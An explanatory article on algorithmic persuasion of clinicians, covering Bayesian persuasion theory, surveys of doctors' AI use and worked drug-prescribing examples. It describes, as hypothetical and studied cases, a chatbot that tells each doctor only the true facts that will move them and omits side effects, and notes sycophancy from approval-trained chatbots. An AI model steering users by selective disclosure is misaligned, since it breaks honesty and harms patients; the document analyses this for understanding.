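# Algorithmic persuasion of clinicians and other experts

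## What is algorithmic persuasion, and who are its expert audiences?

Algorithmic persuasion is the use of a computer system to infer what a person believes and choose messages to shift that person's decision. Economists study it by asking how far a well-informed party can change someone else's choice just by deciding what to reveal. Much of the practical concern is about experts, especially clinicians, because doctors and nurses now ask AI systems about treatment every day, and the answers can affect their patients' care.

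In an imaginary case, two doctors ask the same chatbot whether a new blood thinner would suit a 70-year-old patient with an irregular heartbeat. Dr Adams's earlier questions suggest that she doubts the new drug works any better than the old one, while Dr Brook's suggest that he accepts the benefit but fears bleeding. The chatbot tells Adams that patients on the new drug had fewer strokes in the main trial. It tells Brook that serious bleeding in that trial was no more common on the new drug than on the old one. Both answers are true, but the chatbot doesn't tell either doctor that far more patients stopped taking the new drug because of stomach trouble, and both doctors prescribe it.

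The *sender* is the party that chooses the messages, which may be a company, a hospital, or an AI system acting for either. The *recipient* is the person who receives the message and makes the decision. The *prior* is the probability the recipient gives to a claim before receiving the message, here the claim that this patient would do better on the new drug. The *posterior* is the probability the recipient gives to it afterwards. The *decision threshold* is the lowest probability at which the recipient acts. Suppose Adams starts at 40% and would prescribe at 60%, while Brook starts at 65% but would prescribe only at 85%, because he would blame himself for a bleed. Each is 20 points short, but a fact just strong enough to bring Adams to 60% would still leave Brook below 85%.

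A recipient's *type* is what distinguishes them from other recipients for the sender's purpose, in practice their prior and threshold. *Algorithmic Persuasion Through Simulation* (Harris, Immorlica and colleagues, 2023), a theoretical paper that formalises much of this, likewise allows type to affect both what the recipient believes and how much they stand to gain from acting.

A *message policy* is the rule for which message to send in which circumstances. The chatbot's policy above was roughly to mention strokes to doctors who doubted the benefit, mention bleeding to those who feared harm, and mention stomach trouble to no one. *Tailoring* means choosing or wording a message according to the recipient's type, and a *type-blind* policy treats every recipient alike. *Full disclosure* is a policy of always revealing what the sender knows. A type-blind policy can fall well short of full disclosure.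 For example, a system that withheld the stomach trouble from every doctor equally would be type-blind but as one-sided as the chatbot.

### How the process works

Algorithmic persuasion has four steps: inferring the recipient's type, predicting how they would respond to each possible message, choosing a message according to some objective, and learning from what they then do.

A system can infer a doctor's prior beliefs from her past questions or prescriptions, but it does not need a long record. If she types "is the bleeding risk really no higher?", that question alone reveals much of what she already believes.

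For prediction, Harris and colleagues imagine a "simulation oracle". The sender gives it a message policy and a message, and it returns the action that this particular recipient would take. They explain that the oracle may represent experiments on users or a machine-learning model that forecasts behaviour. Businesses already do cruder versions of this, as when a start-up rehearses its pitch on small venture funds before approaching a large one. In practice, inference and prediction overlap. If a simulated Adams still refuses after the bleeding result but agrees after the stroke result, the sender learns what she doubts and can choose its next test accordingly.

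Persuasion and advice differ in their objective. In the model of Harris and colleagues, the sender gains whenever the recipient acts, regardless of whether the product is any good. If the objective were the patient's health instead, the same methods would look like good teaching. A senior colleague who knew that Brook worried about bleeding would also begin with the bleeding data, but she would then mention the stomach trouble. So a system that infers a doctor's beliefs and predicts their reactions could be either advising or persuading them.

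The system records whether the doctor prescribed, clicked or asked a follow-up question, and adjusts. *Bayesian persuasion* is an economic model of a sender who shifts decisions by choosing what information to reveal, without lying. The basic game in Harris and colleagues ends after one decision, but they contrast it with an "online" version of Bayesian persuasion, in which the sender starts out ignorant and learns from one recipient after another. Learning can also produce results that nobody intended. Engineers who reward a chatbot for its users' approval can end up with *sycophancy*, a tendency to agree with whatever the user appears to believe, without anyone having written a rule about beliefs.

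### Goal, tailoring and knowledge

Arguments about persuasive AI often conflate three questions: whose goal the system serves, whether its messages depend on the recipient, and whether the recipient knows either of those facts. Any combination of answers is possible. For example, a printed leaflet can serve a drug company and be identical for every reader, and a tutor can tailor every sentence while serving only the pupil. Below are the answers for four familiar cases.

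| Example | Whose goal? | Does the message depend on the clinician? | What does the clinician know? |
|---|---|---|---|
| Ordinary decision support, such as a drug-interaction alert | The hospital's and the patient's | No, only on the patient | The source and the purpose |
| Sales representative | The drug company's | Yes | Who the employer is, but perhaps not what the company knows about her |
| Hospital reminder | The hospital's: safety, cost or both | Sometimes | The source, but not always the purpose |
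| Sponsored chatbot | The user's and the advertisers', in unclear proportion | Possibly | That advertisers pay, but not whether the money affects the answers |

*Clinical decision support* is software that gives clinicians alerts, recommendations or answers about patient care. Its output varies widely with patient details such as kidney function and other medications, but two doctors who open the same patient's record see the same alert. Tailoring means changing the message to fit the doctor's own doubts or habits, not just the patient's details.

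The hospital reminder is an awkward case because the doctor can't tell its purpose from the wording alone. A message that reads "you prescribe more antibiotics than most of your colleagues" is tailored, since it draws on the doctor's own record. The hospital may send it to slow the spread of resistant bacteria, but it might send an almost identical message about an expensive scan to save money.

OpenEvidence, a US service that answers clinicians' medical questions, is a large real example of a sponsored chatbot. It is free to users, and drug and device companies pay for it through advertising, according to Boing Boing's *Two-thirds of US doctors now ask an AI chatbot for treatment advice* (2026), which relays reporting by NBC News. Advertising revenue alone is not evidence that advertisers shape the answers, but it gives clinicians reason to ask whether they do.

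*Covert influence* is influence whose existence, purpose or sponsor the recipient does not know. (Philosophers disagree about whether covert tailoring amounts to manipulation.) The economic model differs most from clinical practice in what it assumes the recipient knows. Harris and colleagues assume that the recipient sees the message policy before any message arrives, so it makes no difference to the recipient whether the sender also reveals how it chose the policy. A real doctor hardly ever sees the policy. If Brook knew that the chatbot mentioned side effects only when a doctor asked, he could ask about them.

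### How many clinicians use AI, and for what

The American Medical Association, the largest US doctors' organisation, surveyed 1,692 physicians in January and February 2026 for its *2026 Physician Survey on Augmented Intelligence* (2026). Of those who answered the question on use, 72% said they had brought at least one AI application into their practice, up from 48% in 2024 and 38% in 2023. The association's summary presents its headline figure, 81%, as the share who currently use AI, but this includes the 9% who were unsure what their practice offered, so 72% is the better figure. The survey's list of applications also grew from 15 to 17 between the last two surveys, which probably accounts for a little of the rise.

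Physicians' use of AI has grown fastest in summarizing medical research and standards of care, a task in which the system selects the evidence a doctor sees. This was the most common use in 2026, at 39% of physicians, up from 13% two years earlier. Discharge instructions, care plans and progress notes followed at 30%, and only 17% used AI to assist with diagnosis.

Other surveys have similar findings, but they ask different questions, so their figures can't be read as a single trend. Doximity, an online network for US physicians, found that 47% of those it surveyed in spring 2025 used AI in practice, compared with 63% of those it surveyed between November 2025 and January 2026. *Despite concerns, AI becomes daily fixture in physician workflows* (Vaidya, 2026) cites a newer Doximity survey showing that more than half were using AI daily by November 2026. There is less evidence on nurses. Wolters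 Kluwer's *Clinical AI tool adoption is rapidly growing* reports that 44% of nurses and 52% of doctors use generative AI daily. Both companies sell products in this market, and all of these figures are self-reported by clinicians.

Usage logs avoid that last problem. In October 2026, Vishal Patel and colleagues published an analysis in the medical journal *JAMA* of about 270 million questions that some 950,000 US clinicians had sent to OpenEvidence since January 2024. Monthly active users rose from 355 to 703,265 over that period, according to Harvard Medical School's *First Large-Scale Study Shows How Doctors Use AI in Medicine*. Of the questions, 51.9% concerned clinical decisions. The rest ranged from general medical knowledge to insurance appeal letters and teaching materials, according to Common Sense Family Doctor's *How are clinicians utilizing AI to answer medical questions?* (2026).

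Physicians asked about treatment far more often than diagnosis (33.1% of questions against 13.9%), according to Iamedicale's *OpenEvidence* (2026), a French-language account of the study. Iamedicale adds that most published evaluations of such tools test diagnosis or exam-style questions, so the tools' reliability on the choice of a drug or dose remains largely unknown. This gap matters for algorithmic persuasion because the choice of a drug is the decision a drug company would pay to influence.

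The *JAMA* study by Patel and colleagues has its own limits. Three of its authors work for OpenEvidence, and the journal's publisher licenses content to the platform. As an accompanying editorial pointed out, the study also did not measure whether the answers were right or whether they changed anyone's care. Physicians may use a tool without being influenced by it. In a small 2025 evaluation covering five primary-care patients, described by Common Sense Family Doctor, OpenEvidence's recommendations mostly reinforced what the physicians already planned to do. Bagla et al. (2026) found that hospital physicians used AI mainly to supplement other ways of reaching a decision and preferred tools made for medicine.

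### Why experts are a distinct audience

Experts can check claims against what they know, and clinicians do. Three in four physicians in the November Doximity survey had caught errors in AI output, according to *Daily AI Use Exposes Hospital Policy Deficit* (Yesil, 2026). But noticing an omission is a different skill from catching an error. Everything the chatbot told Adams and Brook would pass a fact-check. To see the problem, they would have had to know the trial well enough to notice that the chatbot had left out the part about stomach trouble.

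Clinicians also often ask about fields other than their own. Depending on the specialty, between 35% and 88% of questions in the *JAMA* study fell outside the clinician's field, with the highest share in emergency medicine, according to Nonalgorithmic's *When the answer will be there* (2026). Among surgeons, 70% of questions were not about surgery. This is sensible, since people don't need to look up what they already know, but it means that the expert asking is often closer to an educated generalist, and more open to *automation bias*, the tendency to accept a machine's output with too little checking.

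Another, more speculative worry is that people who rely on an outside source may not remember enough to check it. Nonalgorithmic describes an experiment at University College London in which 36 young adults looked at pictures in a brain scanner. The researchers then told them to remember the pictures, forget them, or rely on a reminder that would come with the test. A computer model that could distinguish remembering from forgetting in the scans classed 76% of the "rely on a reminder" moments as forgetting. Remembering pictures is very different from remembering drug doses, and the experiment didn't test clinical judgement. Still, the heaviest users of OpenEvidence, relative to their numbers, are physicians within ten years of graduation, who have had the least time to build up the knowledge they would need to check it.

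Lack of time makes checking even harder. Around the turn of the century, John Ely and colleagues watched 103 family physicians at work and recorded 1,101 questions that came up during patient care. The physicians looked for answers to only 399 of them and spent an average of less than two minutes on each search. Online references have not entirely solved this problem. In a 2022 study of 31 generalist physicians, 93% of questions had an answer online, but about a third took more than five minutes to find, which is too slow with a patient in the room. A system that replies in seconds removes the delay, but a doctor with two minutes to spare may see only the evidence it selects.

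Experts also leave records. A doctor's prescriptions, referrals and test orders show her past decisions in a detail that few shoppers or voters produce about themselves. OpenEvidence requires the identifier that the federal government issues to each licensed US provider, so its operator can connect a question to a named clinician. These questions can be more informative than a prescription record, because a doctor who describes a patient and asks what to do also reveals what she is unsure of. Such data are unusually good for inferring an expert's type, but establishing what companies actually do with them requires separate evidence.

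Finally, an expert's errors affect other people. A shopper who buys the wrong phone after following an algorithm's recommendation bears the loss himself, but when Adams prescribes the wrong drug, the patient takes it. The economic model has only two players, the sender and the recipient, so the patient matters in it only to the extent that the recipient cares about her. Judges and loan officers also decide for people who never see the message and so cannot discount a slanted answer or ask for a missing figure.

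## How can a message that contains no lie still steer a decision?

True statements could mislead Adams and Brook because they did not know that the chatbot was selecting its facts. But a sender can steer a decision even when the recipient reasons perfectly and knows exactly how and why the sender chooses its messages. *Bayesian Persuasion* (Kamenica and Gentzkow, 2011) proves this and illustrates it with a prosecutor who decides which investigations to run but must report every result to the judge. The judge knows that only 30% of defendants are guilty, yet she convicts 60% of them. The same result, with the same numbers, can occur when the recipient is a doctor.

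### One doctor and one drug

Suppose a new drug is better than the old one for 30% of patients, and the doctor can't tell which ones. She gains 1 when she prescribes it to someone who does better on it, loses 1 when she prescribes it to someone who doesn't, and gets 0 when she stays with the old drug. If she gives probability μ to the new drug being better for a patient, her expected gain from prescribing it is μ − (1 − μ), or 2μ − 1. That is zero or more when μ is at least 50%, which is her decision threshold. Her prior is 30%, so without further information she prescribes the new drug to nobody.

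The drug's maker wants as many prescriptions as possible, and it supplies software that can identify from the medical record who would benefit. If the software displays "recommended" only for the 30 patients in every 100 who would benefit, the doctor prescribes the drug for those 30. The company gets more prescriptions if the software also displays "recommended" for 30 of the other 70. The doctor knows the rule, so she knows that a recommendation is right exactly half the time, and she prescribes for all 60. For the remaining 40, the software displays "not recommended", and she can be certain that the old drug is the right choice.

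The company could get the same result with a blood test, which would avoid the possible objection that "recommended" is a lie when the patient won't benefit. It designs the test to come out positive for every patient who would benefit and for 3/7 of those who wouldn't (a sensitivity of 100% and a specificity of 57%), publishes both figures, and reports each result accurately. The company influences the doctor only by choosing how crude the test is.

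This works because the doctor's decision depends only on whether her belief that a patient will benefit reaches 50%. Full disclosure raises her belief to 100% for 30 patients, which is far more certainty than the company needs. By grouping them with 30 patients who won't benefit, the company lowers her belief to 50% and doubles the number of prescriptions to 60. If it added any more patients who won't benefit, her belief would fall below 50% and she wouldn't prescribe to anyone in the group.

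At exactly 50%, the doctor is indifferent between prescribing and refusing, and Kamenica and Gentzkow assume that she prescribes. This assumption barely affects the result. If the software recommended the drug to 42% of the unsuitable patients instead of 3/7 (about 43%), she would strictly prefer to prescribe, and the company would still get about 59 prescriptions per 100 patients. Lipnowski, Ravid and Shishkin (2024) proved more generally in *Perfect Bayesian Persuasion* that the sender's payoff typically doesn't depend on how an indifferent recipient chooses.

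### The general formula

Let p be the doctor's prior and t her threshold, with p below t. The software always recommends the drug when it is better, and recommends it with probability q when it isn't. After a recommendation, the doctor's posterior is

p / (p + (1 − p)q).

The company wants q as large as possible without this falling below t, which gives q = p(1 − t) / (t(1 − p)). The share of all patients who get the drug is then

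p + (1 − p)q = p/t.

No other policy can do better. Before seeing the evidence, a doctor who updates correctly can't expect it to raise or lower her belief on average, so her posteriors must average out to her prior, p. If she prescribes only when her posterior is at least t, and does so for a share s of patients, those patients alone contribute at least s × t to that average. So s × t can't exceed p, which means s can't exceed p/t.

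With a prior of 30% and a threshold of 50%, the limit is 60%. A doctor with the same prior who thinks a wrong prescription is three times as bad as a right one is good has a threshold of 75%, which lowers the limit to 40%. The limit is 67% for Adams (prior 40%, threshold 60%) and 76% for Brook (prior 65%, threshold 85%). The company's best rule would recommend the drug for 44% of unsuitable patients if Adams were reading and 33% if Brook were, so the company would like to know which doctor is reading. If a doctor's prior is already above her threshold, the company's best policy is to tell her nothing.

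Full disclosure is worth 0.3 per patient to the doctor in the main example, since she makes 30 right prescriptions per 100 patients and no wrong ones. Under the company's rule she makes 30 right and 30 wrong, so the value falls to 0, the same as if she had no information. She does become certain about 40 patients, but she wasn't going to prescribe the new drug to them anyway.

Kamenica and Gentzkow point out that even a little extra information would help a recipient whom the message has barely persuaded. A doctor would therefore benefit most from a second opinion when the software recommends the drug. That opinion can help even if it comes from a source with the same goal as the software's. *Benefits from non-competing persuaders* (Wu, 2017) studies senders who all want the same action whatever the facts. A single sender's best policy never benefits the decision maker, but several senders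 can end up with highly informative policies that do.

Patients can do worse than the doctor. Suppose a wrong prescription does a patient 2 units of harm, though the doctor counts it as 1. The 30 right prescriptions then do patients 30 units of good and the 30 wrong ones do 60 units of harm, so patients would have been better off if the doctor had never installed the software.

### Cheap talk and verifiable evidence

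The company gets its 60 prescriptions only because it can commit to a rule. If it could choose the message freely for each patient, and nobody could check the message, it would be what economists call *cheap talk*. The company would display "recommended" every time, and the doctor, expecting this, would learn nothing and prescribe to nobody.

Suppose instead that the evidence is verifiable, so the company can withhold a test result but can't forge one. It will show the result whenever the patient would benefit, so the doctor can infer from a missing result that the patient wouldn't. Either way, she learns whether the patient would benefit. *Rules and Commitment in Communication* (Fréchette, Lizzeri and Perego, 2019) fits all of these cases into a single model, which gives the following results for the drug example.

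| What the company can do | Prescriptions per 100 patients | Of which right | Doctor's average value |
|---|---|---|---|
| Send no message | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| Say anything, unchecked (cheap talk) | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| Withhold evidence but not forge it | 30 | 30 | 0.3 |
| Disclose everything | 30 | 30 | 0.3 |
| Commit to the rule of its choice | 60 | 30 | 0 |

Real people don't always treat silence as bad news. *Is No News (Perceived As) Bad News?* (Jin, Luca and Martin, 2021) reports a laboratory game in which senders disclosed favourable information and withheld the rest. Many recipients were not sceptical enough about the missing information unless they had repeated feedback. A doctor also has to know that there was something to disclose. Adams could have taken the chatbot's silence about stomach trouble as a warning only if she had known that it had the figure and would have mentioned it if it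 were good.

### How much commitment does the sender need?

Kamenica and Gentzkow concede that commitment is a strong assumption, but they list settings where it roughly holds. US prosecutors have a legal duty to disclose evidence that favours the accused. A drug company that wants a major medical journal to consider its trial results must register the trial's design before enrolling anyone, so it can choose a convenient design but can't easily change it afterwards. Harris and colleagues add that a seller may keep to a policy to protect its reputation. Software partly meets the assumption because it can apply the same rule to every patient, but its owner can usually change the rule overnight without telling the doctor.

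A sender can persuade without being perfectly reliable. In the model of Fréchette and colleagues, the sender announces a rule but follows it only with some probability, and otherwise sends whichever message serves it best. Suppose the drug company announces full disclosure but displays "recommended" for every patient whenever it breaks its word. If it does so 3/7 of the time, then 3/7 of unsuitable patients get a false recommendation, which is the rate the company wanted. It therefore still gets all 60 prescriptions if it keeps its word at least 4/7 of the time (57%). If it is any less reliable, no announcement can raise the doctor's confidence to 50%, and it gets no prescriptions.

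*Persuasion via Weak Institutions* (Lipnowski, Ravid and Shishkin, 2022) shows that such sudden collapses are common, and that the recipient can gain from a less credible sender when there are more than two options. In the paper's example, a head of state wants a firm to invest and commissions a report from the central bank. If the bank is fully independent, the leader orders a vague report and the firm expects a profit of 1/4, the same as with no report. If the bank resists political pressure only two-thirds of the time, the leader has to order a completely honest report to be believed, and the firm's expected profit rises to 1/3.

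Fréchette and colleagues also tested the theory on 384 students at New York University. A computer drew a ball from an urn with two blue balls and one red. One student, the sender, earned $2 if another student, the guesser, guessed red. The guesser earned $2 for being right. The researchers varied how often the sender's announced rule was binding and whether the messages were verifiable. They scored the messages from 0 (useless) to 1 (fully revealing) by how well an ideal reasoner could have guessed from them.

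| Messages | Rule binding 20% of the time: predicted / observed | Rule always binding: predicted / observed |
|---|---|---|
| Unverifiable | 0 / 0.00 | 0.50 / 0.34 |
| Verifiable | 1 / 0.90 | 0.50 / 0.77 |

Commitment made unverifiable messages more informative and verifiable ones less so, as the theory predicts. The theory also predicts that the two kinds of message will be equally informative when the rule is fully binding, but in the experiment they were far apart. The researchers attribute much of this gap to senders who ignored their own power to commit. When the rule was binding 80% of the time, about a third of the strategies were of this kind. A company with analysts and a large budget would probably make this mistake less often than students did, so the experiment may understate what a practised sender could achieve.

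### When the doctor can't see the policy

In practice the doctor rarely sees the rule, so she has to guess it. If she guesses that the company will say anything to make a sale, she ignores the software, as with cheap talk. But if she takes "recommended" to mean what it would mean from a trusted colleague, the company can display the word for every patient. She then makes 30 right prescriptions and 70 wrong ones, for an average value of −0.4, which is worse than having no software.

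So the p/t formula also protects the recipient. Kamenica and Gentzkow proved that the sender can't do better in any other communication game with a rational recipient, and they add that if persuasion systematically harms recipients in practice, limited rationality may be why. A doctor who is rational but doesn't know the software's rule can recover some of the protection by counting its recommendations. If she knows that 30% of patients benefit and sees the software recommend the drug to 60%, at most half of its recommendations can be right. But she needs an independent source for the 30% figure and enough patients for the count to be reliable.

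A recipient who reasons well can cope with a surprising amount of secrecy. Arieli and Stewart (2025), in *Bayesian Persuasion without Commitment*, consider a sender, such as a drug company applying for approval, that runs an unknown number of trials and reveals only the results it likes. In one of their examples the prior is 50% and the threshold is 75%, so the formula allows approval 67% of the time. Suppose the company can run two trials on average. It repeats the same trial as often as it can and submits one favourable result if it has any. It still reaches 67%, but only by using a more demanding trial. Taken at face value, the favourable result would raise the regulator's belief to 83%, but the regulator marks this down to 75% because the company may be hiding failures. To make this correction, the regulator must know how likely each number of trials is. If regulators took results at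 face value, the company could win approval with a laxer trial.

Even a doctor who knows the rule may not update on it correctly. *Bayes' rule* is the formula for combining a prior with new evidence, and *Dynamic Non-Bayesian Persuasion* (2025) reviews a framework by de Clippel and Zhang for senders who know how a recipient departs from it. In a common model of such errors, due to the economist David Grether, people give too much or too little weight to the prior or to the evidence. Suppose the doctor underweights her prior, using the square root of the true prior odds of 3 to 7. The company can then get 76% of patients on the drug, and her average value falls to −0.16. If she instead underweights the evidence by the same amount, the company can get only 43% of patients on the drug, and her value rises to 0.17. The doctor is therefore easier to exploit if she gives too little weight to how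 rarely the drug helps, and harder to exploit if she is slow to change her mind.

The students in the urn experiment didn't follow Bayes' rule either, but most were more likely to guess red the stronger the evidence for red. The sender still had an incentive to obscure part of the truth from such people, but the best policy was to reveal somewhat more than the theory says. The exact figure of 60% therefore depends on the assumption that people follow Bayes' rule.

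### Senders who care about the patient

If the sender wants only what is best for the patient, and the doctor reasons well, full disclosure is optimal, because better information can only improve her choices. But a little concern for patients may not be enough to bring about full disclosure. Suppose the drug company gains 1 from every prescription and also counts each patient's gain or loss with weight w. A false recommendation then adds 1 to the company's payoff and subtracts w. If w is below 1, the company uses the same rule as a company that doesn't care about patients at all, and if w is above 1, it discloses everything. Kamenica and Gentzkow find a similar jump in their example of a lobbyist who commissions a study for a politician. A lobbyist who gives more than half the weight to the public interest wants a fully revealing study, and one who gives less than half wants no study.

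Good intentions also leave a harder problem when the recipient is biased. Bißbort, Heyen and Shayegh, in *Inform and persuade* (2026), use the example of a clinician treating a form of malaria that can return from dormant parasites in the liver. The drugs that clear these parasites are dangerous for patients with a certain inherited enzyme deficiency, and the clinician can choose between a medium-accuracy and a high-accuracy test for it. If the patient misreads evidence or overlooks some of the consequences, a more accurate test can sometimes lead to a worse choice. Even so, the economists find that full disclosure remains the best policy. Within their model, then, a benevolent sender can't use the recipient's bias as an excuse for holding evidence back. (Whether it would be wrong to do so is a separate question.)

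Alignment matters even more when the sender is able to lie. In *Provider Altruism and Medical Fraud*, Gertler and Kwan (2026) audited providers of malaria treatment and measured their altruism with a game played for real money. Among providers who ordered a malaria test, the most profit-motivated quarter reported 16 percentage points more false positives and sold 20 points more antimalarial drugs than the more altruistic ones. They also selectively hid diagnostic evidence from patients. Nearly all the providers knew the correct procedure, so ignorance doesn't explain the difference.

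### Physicians as persuaders

Outside the laboratory, evidence on the model is "quite sparse", according to *Revealed Bayesian Persuasion* (2025). The main medical example is Xiang's *Physicians as Persuaders* (2026; working paper 2019), in which the clinician is the sender and the patient is the recipient. A physician examines a patient with neck arthritis, learns how much surgery would help, and recommends either surgery or drugs. The physician cares somewhat about the patient but also earns a share of what the hospital charges, which is more for surgery. The patient knows about this incentive and follows the advice only if it still seems worthwhile on average.

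In this model the physician recommends surgery whenever its benefit exceeds a cutoff, which is lower than the one a fully informed patient would set. Because benefits vary continuously, even modest concern for patients does some good by limiting misdirection to those for whom surgery is slightly worse than drugs. Insurance makes misdirection easier because a patient who pays less for surgery needs less convincing, which corresponds to a lower threshold in the p/t formula.

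Xiang tested this on insurance claims from a Chinese city, where a policy change had widened the gap between hospitals' charges for surgery and for other treatment. Afterwards patients had surgery nearly three times as often, with no clear effect on readmissions within 30 days. The effect was 1.5 times as large for patients with more generous insurance, as the model predicts. Xiang then estimated the model. Only 8% of patients had surgery, but almost half of those would have chosen otherwise had they known what their physicians knew. Physicians gave patients' interests a weight of about 11%, and patients' scepticism set the limit on how far 73% of physicians could push surgery.

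The "almost half" figure is an inference, because claims data record treatments and prices but not what physicians told their patients. It depends on the model describing patients' knowledge correctly. The model gets some support from a real reform elsewhere in China that increased physicians' share of hospital revenue and raised surgery rates by 21%. When Xiang simulated an increase in that share from 20% to 100%, surgery rates rose by 18% for less insured patients and 23% for more insured ones. A version of the model without sceptical patients failed to match the reform. As for commitment, Xiang cites theoretical work by Lin and Liu showing that patients don't need to see a physician's rule as long as they can see how often the physician recommends each treatment.

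According to Xiang's estimates, fully informing patients would remove the misdirection just as well as removing physicians' financial incentives. Patients can turn to an AI chatbot for information, but the chatbot is another sender and can steer them too. In an experiment by Chen, Li and colleagues (2026), some patients had access to a chatbot, which routinely warned them against medicines but recommended diagnostic tests without similar cautions. Physicians prescribed less to these patients and ordered more tests, and the patients became less willing to follow their physicians' advice.

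## What does a system gain by learning what the recipient believes?

The drug company in the one-doctor example knew exactly how much evidence its doctor needed. A company selling to thousands of doctors usually doesn't know how much each one needs, so it has to choose one rule for everybody. A rule that convinces sceptical doctors has to be fairly accurate, and doctors who would have settled for weaker evidence benefit from that accuracy too. They lose this benefit once the company learns who they are and can use a less accurate rule for them.

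### Ready and cautious doctors

As before, the new drug is better for 30 patients in every 100, and the company's software can tell which ones. Suppose half the doctors are *ready*, with a threshold of 50%, and half are *cautious*, with a threshold of 75%. The cautious doctors have a higher threshold because they think a wrong prescription is three times as bad as a right one is good. All the doctors know the rule the software follows.

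If the company can't tell the doctors apart, it could use the rule from the one-doctor example, which would persuade only the ready ones. That rule's recommendations are right half the time, so ready doctors would prescribe to all 60 recommended patients and cautious doctors to none. The average is 30 prescriptions per 100 patients, which is no better than telling the truth.

The company does better by targeting the cautious doctors. A recommendation then has to be right 75% of the time, so the software can recommend treatment for only 10 unsuitable patients along with the 30 suitable ones. Both groups of doctors prescribe to all 40. A ready doctor makes 30 right prescriptions and 10 wrong ones, for an average value of 0.2 per patient. A cautious doctor makes the same prescriptions but gives each wrong one three times the weight, so her average value is 0.

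Once the company knows each doctor's type, it keeps this rule for the cautious doctors and moves the ready ones to the 60-patient rule. The average rises from 40 prescriptions to 50.

| Rule | Ready doctors prescribe (per 100) | Cautious doctors prescribe (per 100) | Average | Ready doctor's value | Cautious doctor's value |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Full disclosure | 30 | 30 | 30 | 0.3 | 0.3 |
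| One rule, aimed at ready doctors | 60 | 0 | 30 | 0 | 0 |
| One rule, aimed at cautious doctors | 40 | 40 | 40 | 0.2 | 0 |
| A separate rule for each type | 60 | 40 | 50 | 0 | 0 |

The ready doctors and their patients are worse off. All 30 suitable patients were already getting the drug under the single rule, so each of the 20 extra prescriptions a ready doctor writes goes to someone who would do better on the old drug. If the cautious doctors are right about how bad a wrong prescription is, the ready doctors' patients go from no net benefit to a net loss of 60 units per 100 patients. Nothing changes for the cautious doctors, who were already getting no value from the software.

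This result depends on the mix of doctors. If more than two-thirds are ready, the company earns more by not trying to persuade the cautious ones, so a ready doctor's value is already 0 before the company learns anything. Learning the types then only adds the cautious doctors' 40 prescriptions, 30 of which are right, and patients may well be better off. The company gains most from learning types, about 13 extra prescriptions per 100 patients, when exactly two-thirds of doctors are ready, and nothing when all doctors are alike.

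### Why the company can't just ask

If the company asks doctors how much evidence they need and promises each a matching rule, a ready doctor will claim to be cautious. A truthful answer gets her the 60-patient rule, which is worth 0 to her, while claiming to be cautious gets her the 40-patient rule, which is worth 0.2. The company therefore again gets only 40 prescriptions.

Kolotilin, Mylovanov and colleagues (2017), in *Persuasion of a Privately Informed Receiver*, proved that a sender who asks recipients for their type and tailors its disclosure to their answers can't achieve anything that it couldn't achieve with one policy for everyone. The result assumes that the recipient has two options and that the payoffs are linear in the unknown fact. *Persuading an inattentive and privately informed receiver* (2024) extends it to recipients for whom paying attention takes effort.

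So the increase from 40 prescriptions to 50 comes entirely from learning the doctor's type in a way she doesn't control. Her past prescriptions and her questions to a chatbot are good evidence of her type because she produced them for other reasons. If she knew her questions determined which rule she got, she would have a reason to sound more cautious than she is.

Asking can help when the recipient has more than two options, as Kolotilin and colleagues show in a supplement to the paper. Their example is abstract, but it could describe a doctor choosing between no drug, a low dose and a full dose, where the company profits only from the full dose. The company offers ready doctors extra information about which patients would benefit from a low dose. In return, these doctors accept full-dose recommendations for slightly too many patients. Cautious doctors have no use for the extra information,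 since they wouldn't treat those patients anyway. Ready doctors choose the package willingly, so the company doesn't need to find out who they are. Asking can also make the sender's calculations easier. Finding the best policy for unknown types can be computationally intractable, and *Bayesian Persuasion Meets Mechanism Design* (2022) avoids this problem by having the sender offer a menu of policies and recipients choose one by reporting their type.

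Kolotilin and colleagues also describe the company's best single policy when the drug's benefit varies by degree and doctors' types follow something like a bell curve. The company reveals the exact benefit if it is below a cutoff, and otherwise reveals only that it is above the cutoff. If every doctor becomes harder to persuade, the cutoff rises and the company reveals more. Scepticism is therefore partly a public good among doctors, as long as the company has to treat them all alike.

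### Learning a doctor's type by simulation

The simulation oracle of Harris and colleagues lets the sender question a model of the doctor instead of the doctor herself. In the two-type example, the company could ask the oracle, "If the software recommended the drug for the 30 suitable patients and 20 unsuitable ones, would this doctor follow the recommendation?" The recommendation would be right 60% of the time, so a ready doctor would follow it and a cautious one wouldn't. With that single query, the company gains 10 extra prescriptions per 100 patients.

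In the basic version of their model, recipients all have a threshold of 50% but differ in what they believe. Consider a message that the sender sends for a share a of the patients who would benefit and a share b of those who wouldn't. It persuades exactly those doctors who believed, before they saw it, that the chance of benefit was at least

b / (a + b).

For example, a test result that is twice as common among patients who benefit will persuade doctors who started at one-third or above. Each query therefore divides the range of possible beliefs at one point, and the answer shows which side the doctor's belief is on. Harris and colleagues show that the same approach works when doctors differ in their payoffs, as the ready and cautious doctors do.

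The sender can choose each query based on the previous answers, so it can run a binary search. The first query determines whether the doctor is in the easier or the harder half of the types, the second narrows this to a quarter, and the third to an eighth. K queries can distinguish up to 2^K groups, so ten can distinguish up to 1,024.

If there are more types than groups, the sender has to decide where to divide them. Choosing the query that helps most right now can be a mistake. With four types and two queries, the sender should always separate the easiest two types from the hardest two first, even if another query would bring a bigger immediate gain, because only an even split lets the second query identify the exact type. The algorithm of Harris and colleagues first calculates the sender's best payoff for every run of neighbouring types, assuming the sender can't distinguish them any further.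 It then uses these payoffs to find the best set of divisions, working from small sets of types to larger ones. Its running time grows with the cube of the number of types, which is manageable for a computer.

For each group that remains, the sender needs the best single policy. Harris and colleagues find it with a *linear programme*, a standard kind of problem in which one maximises a weighted sum subject to limits that are also weighted sums. To apply it to the drug example, list the doctors' thresholds from lowest to highest as t₁, t₂ and so on, and let Fⱼ be the share of doctors whose threshold is tⱼ or lower. Message j is designed to persuade exactly those doctors. The software sends it for a share aⱼ of suitable patients and bⱼ of unsuitable ones. If p is the prior, the company maximises

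F₁(p·a₁ + (1 − p)·b₁) + F₂(p·a₂ + (1 − p)·b₂) + …

subject to the condition that each message is convincing enough,

p·aⱼ / (p·aⱼ + (1 − p)·bⱼ) ≥ tⱼ,

and the condition that neither the a's nor the b's add up to more than 1. (The fraction becomes a linear condition when multiplied out.)

With ready and cautious doctors, the company must divide its suitable patients between a weak message that convinces only ready doctors and a strong one that convinces both. If it uses the weak message for a share x of them, it gets 30x + 40(1 − x) prescriptions per 100 patients. This is highest at x = 0, so no single rule gets more than 40. More generally, when the drug either suits a patient or doesn't, the best policy never needs more than two messages, however many types of doctor there are.

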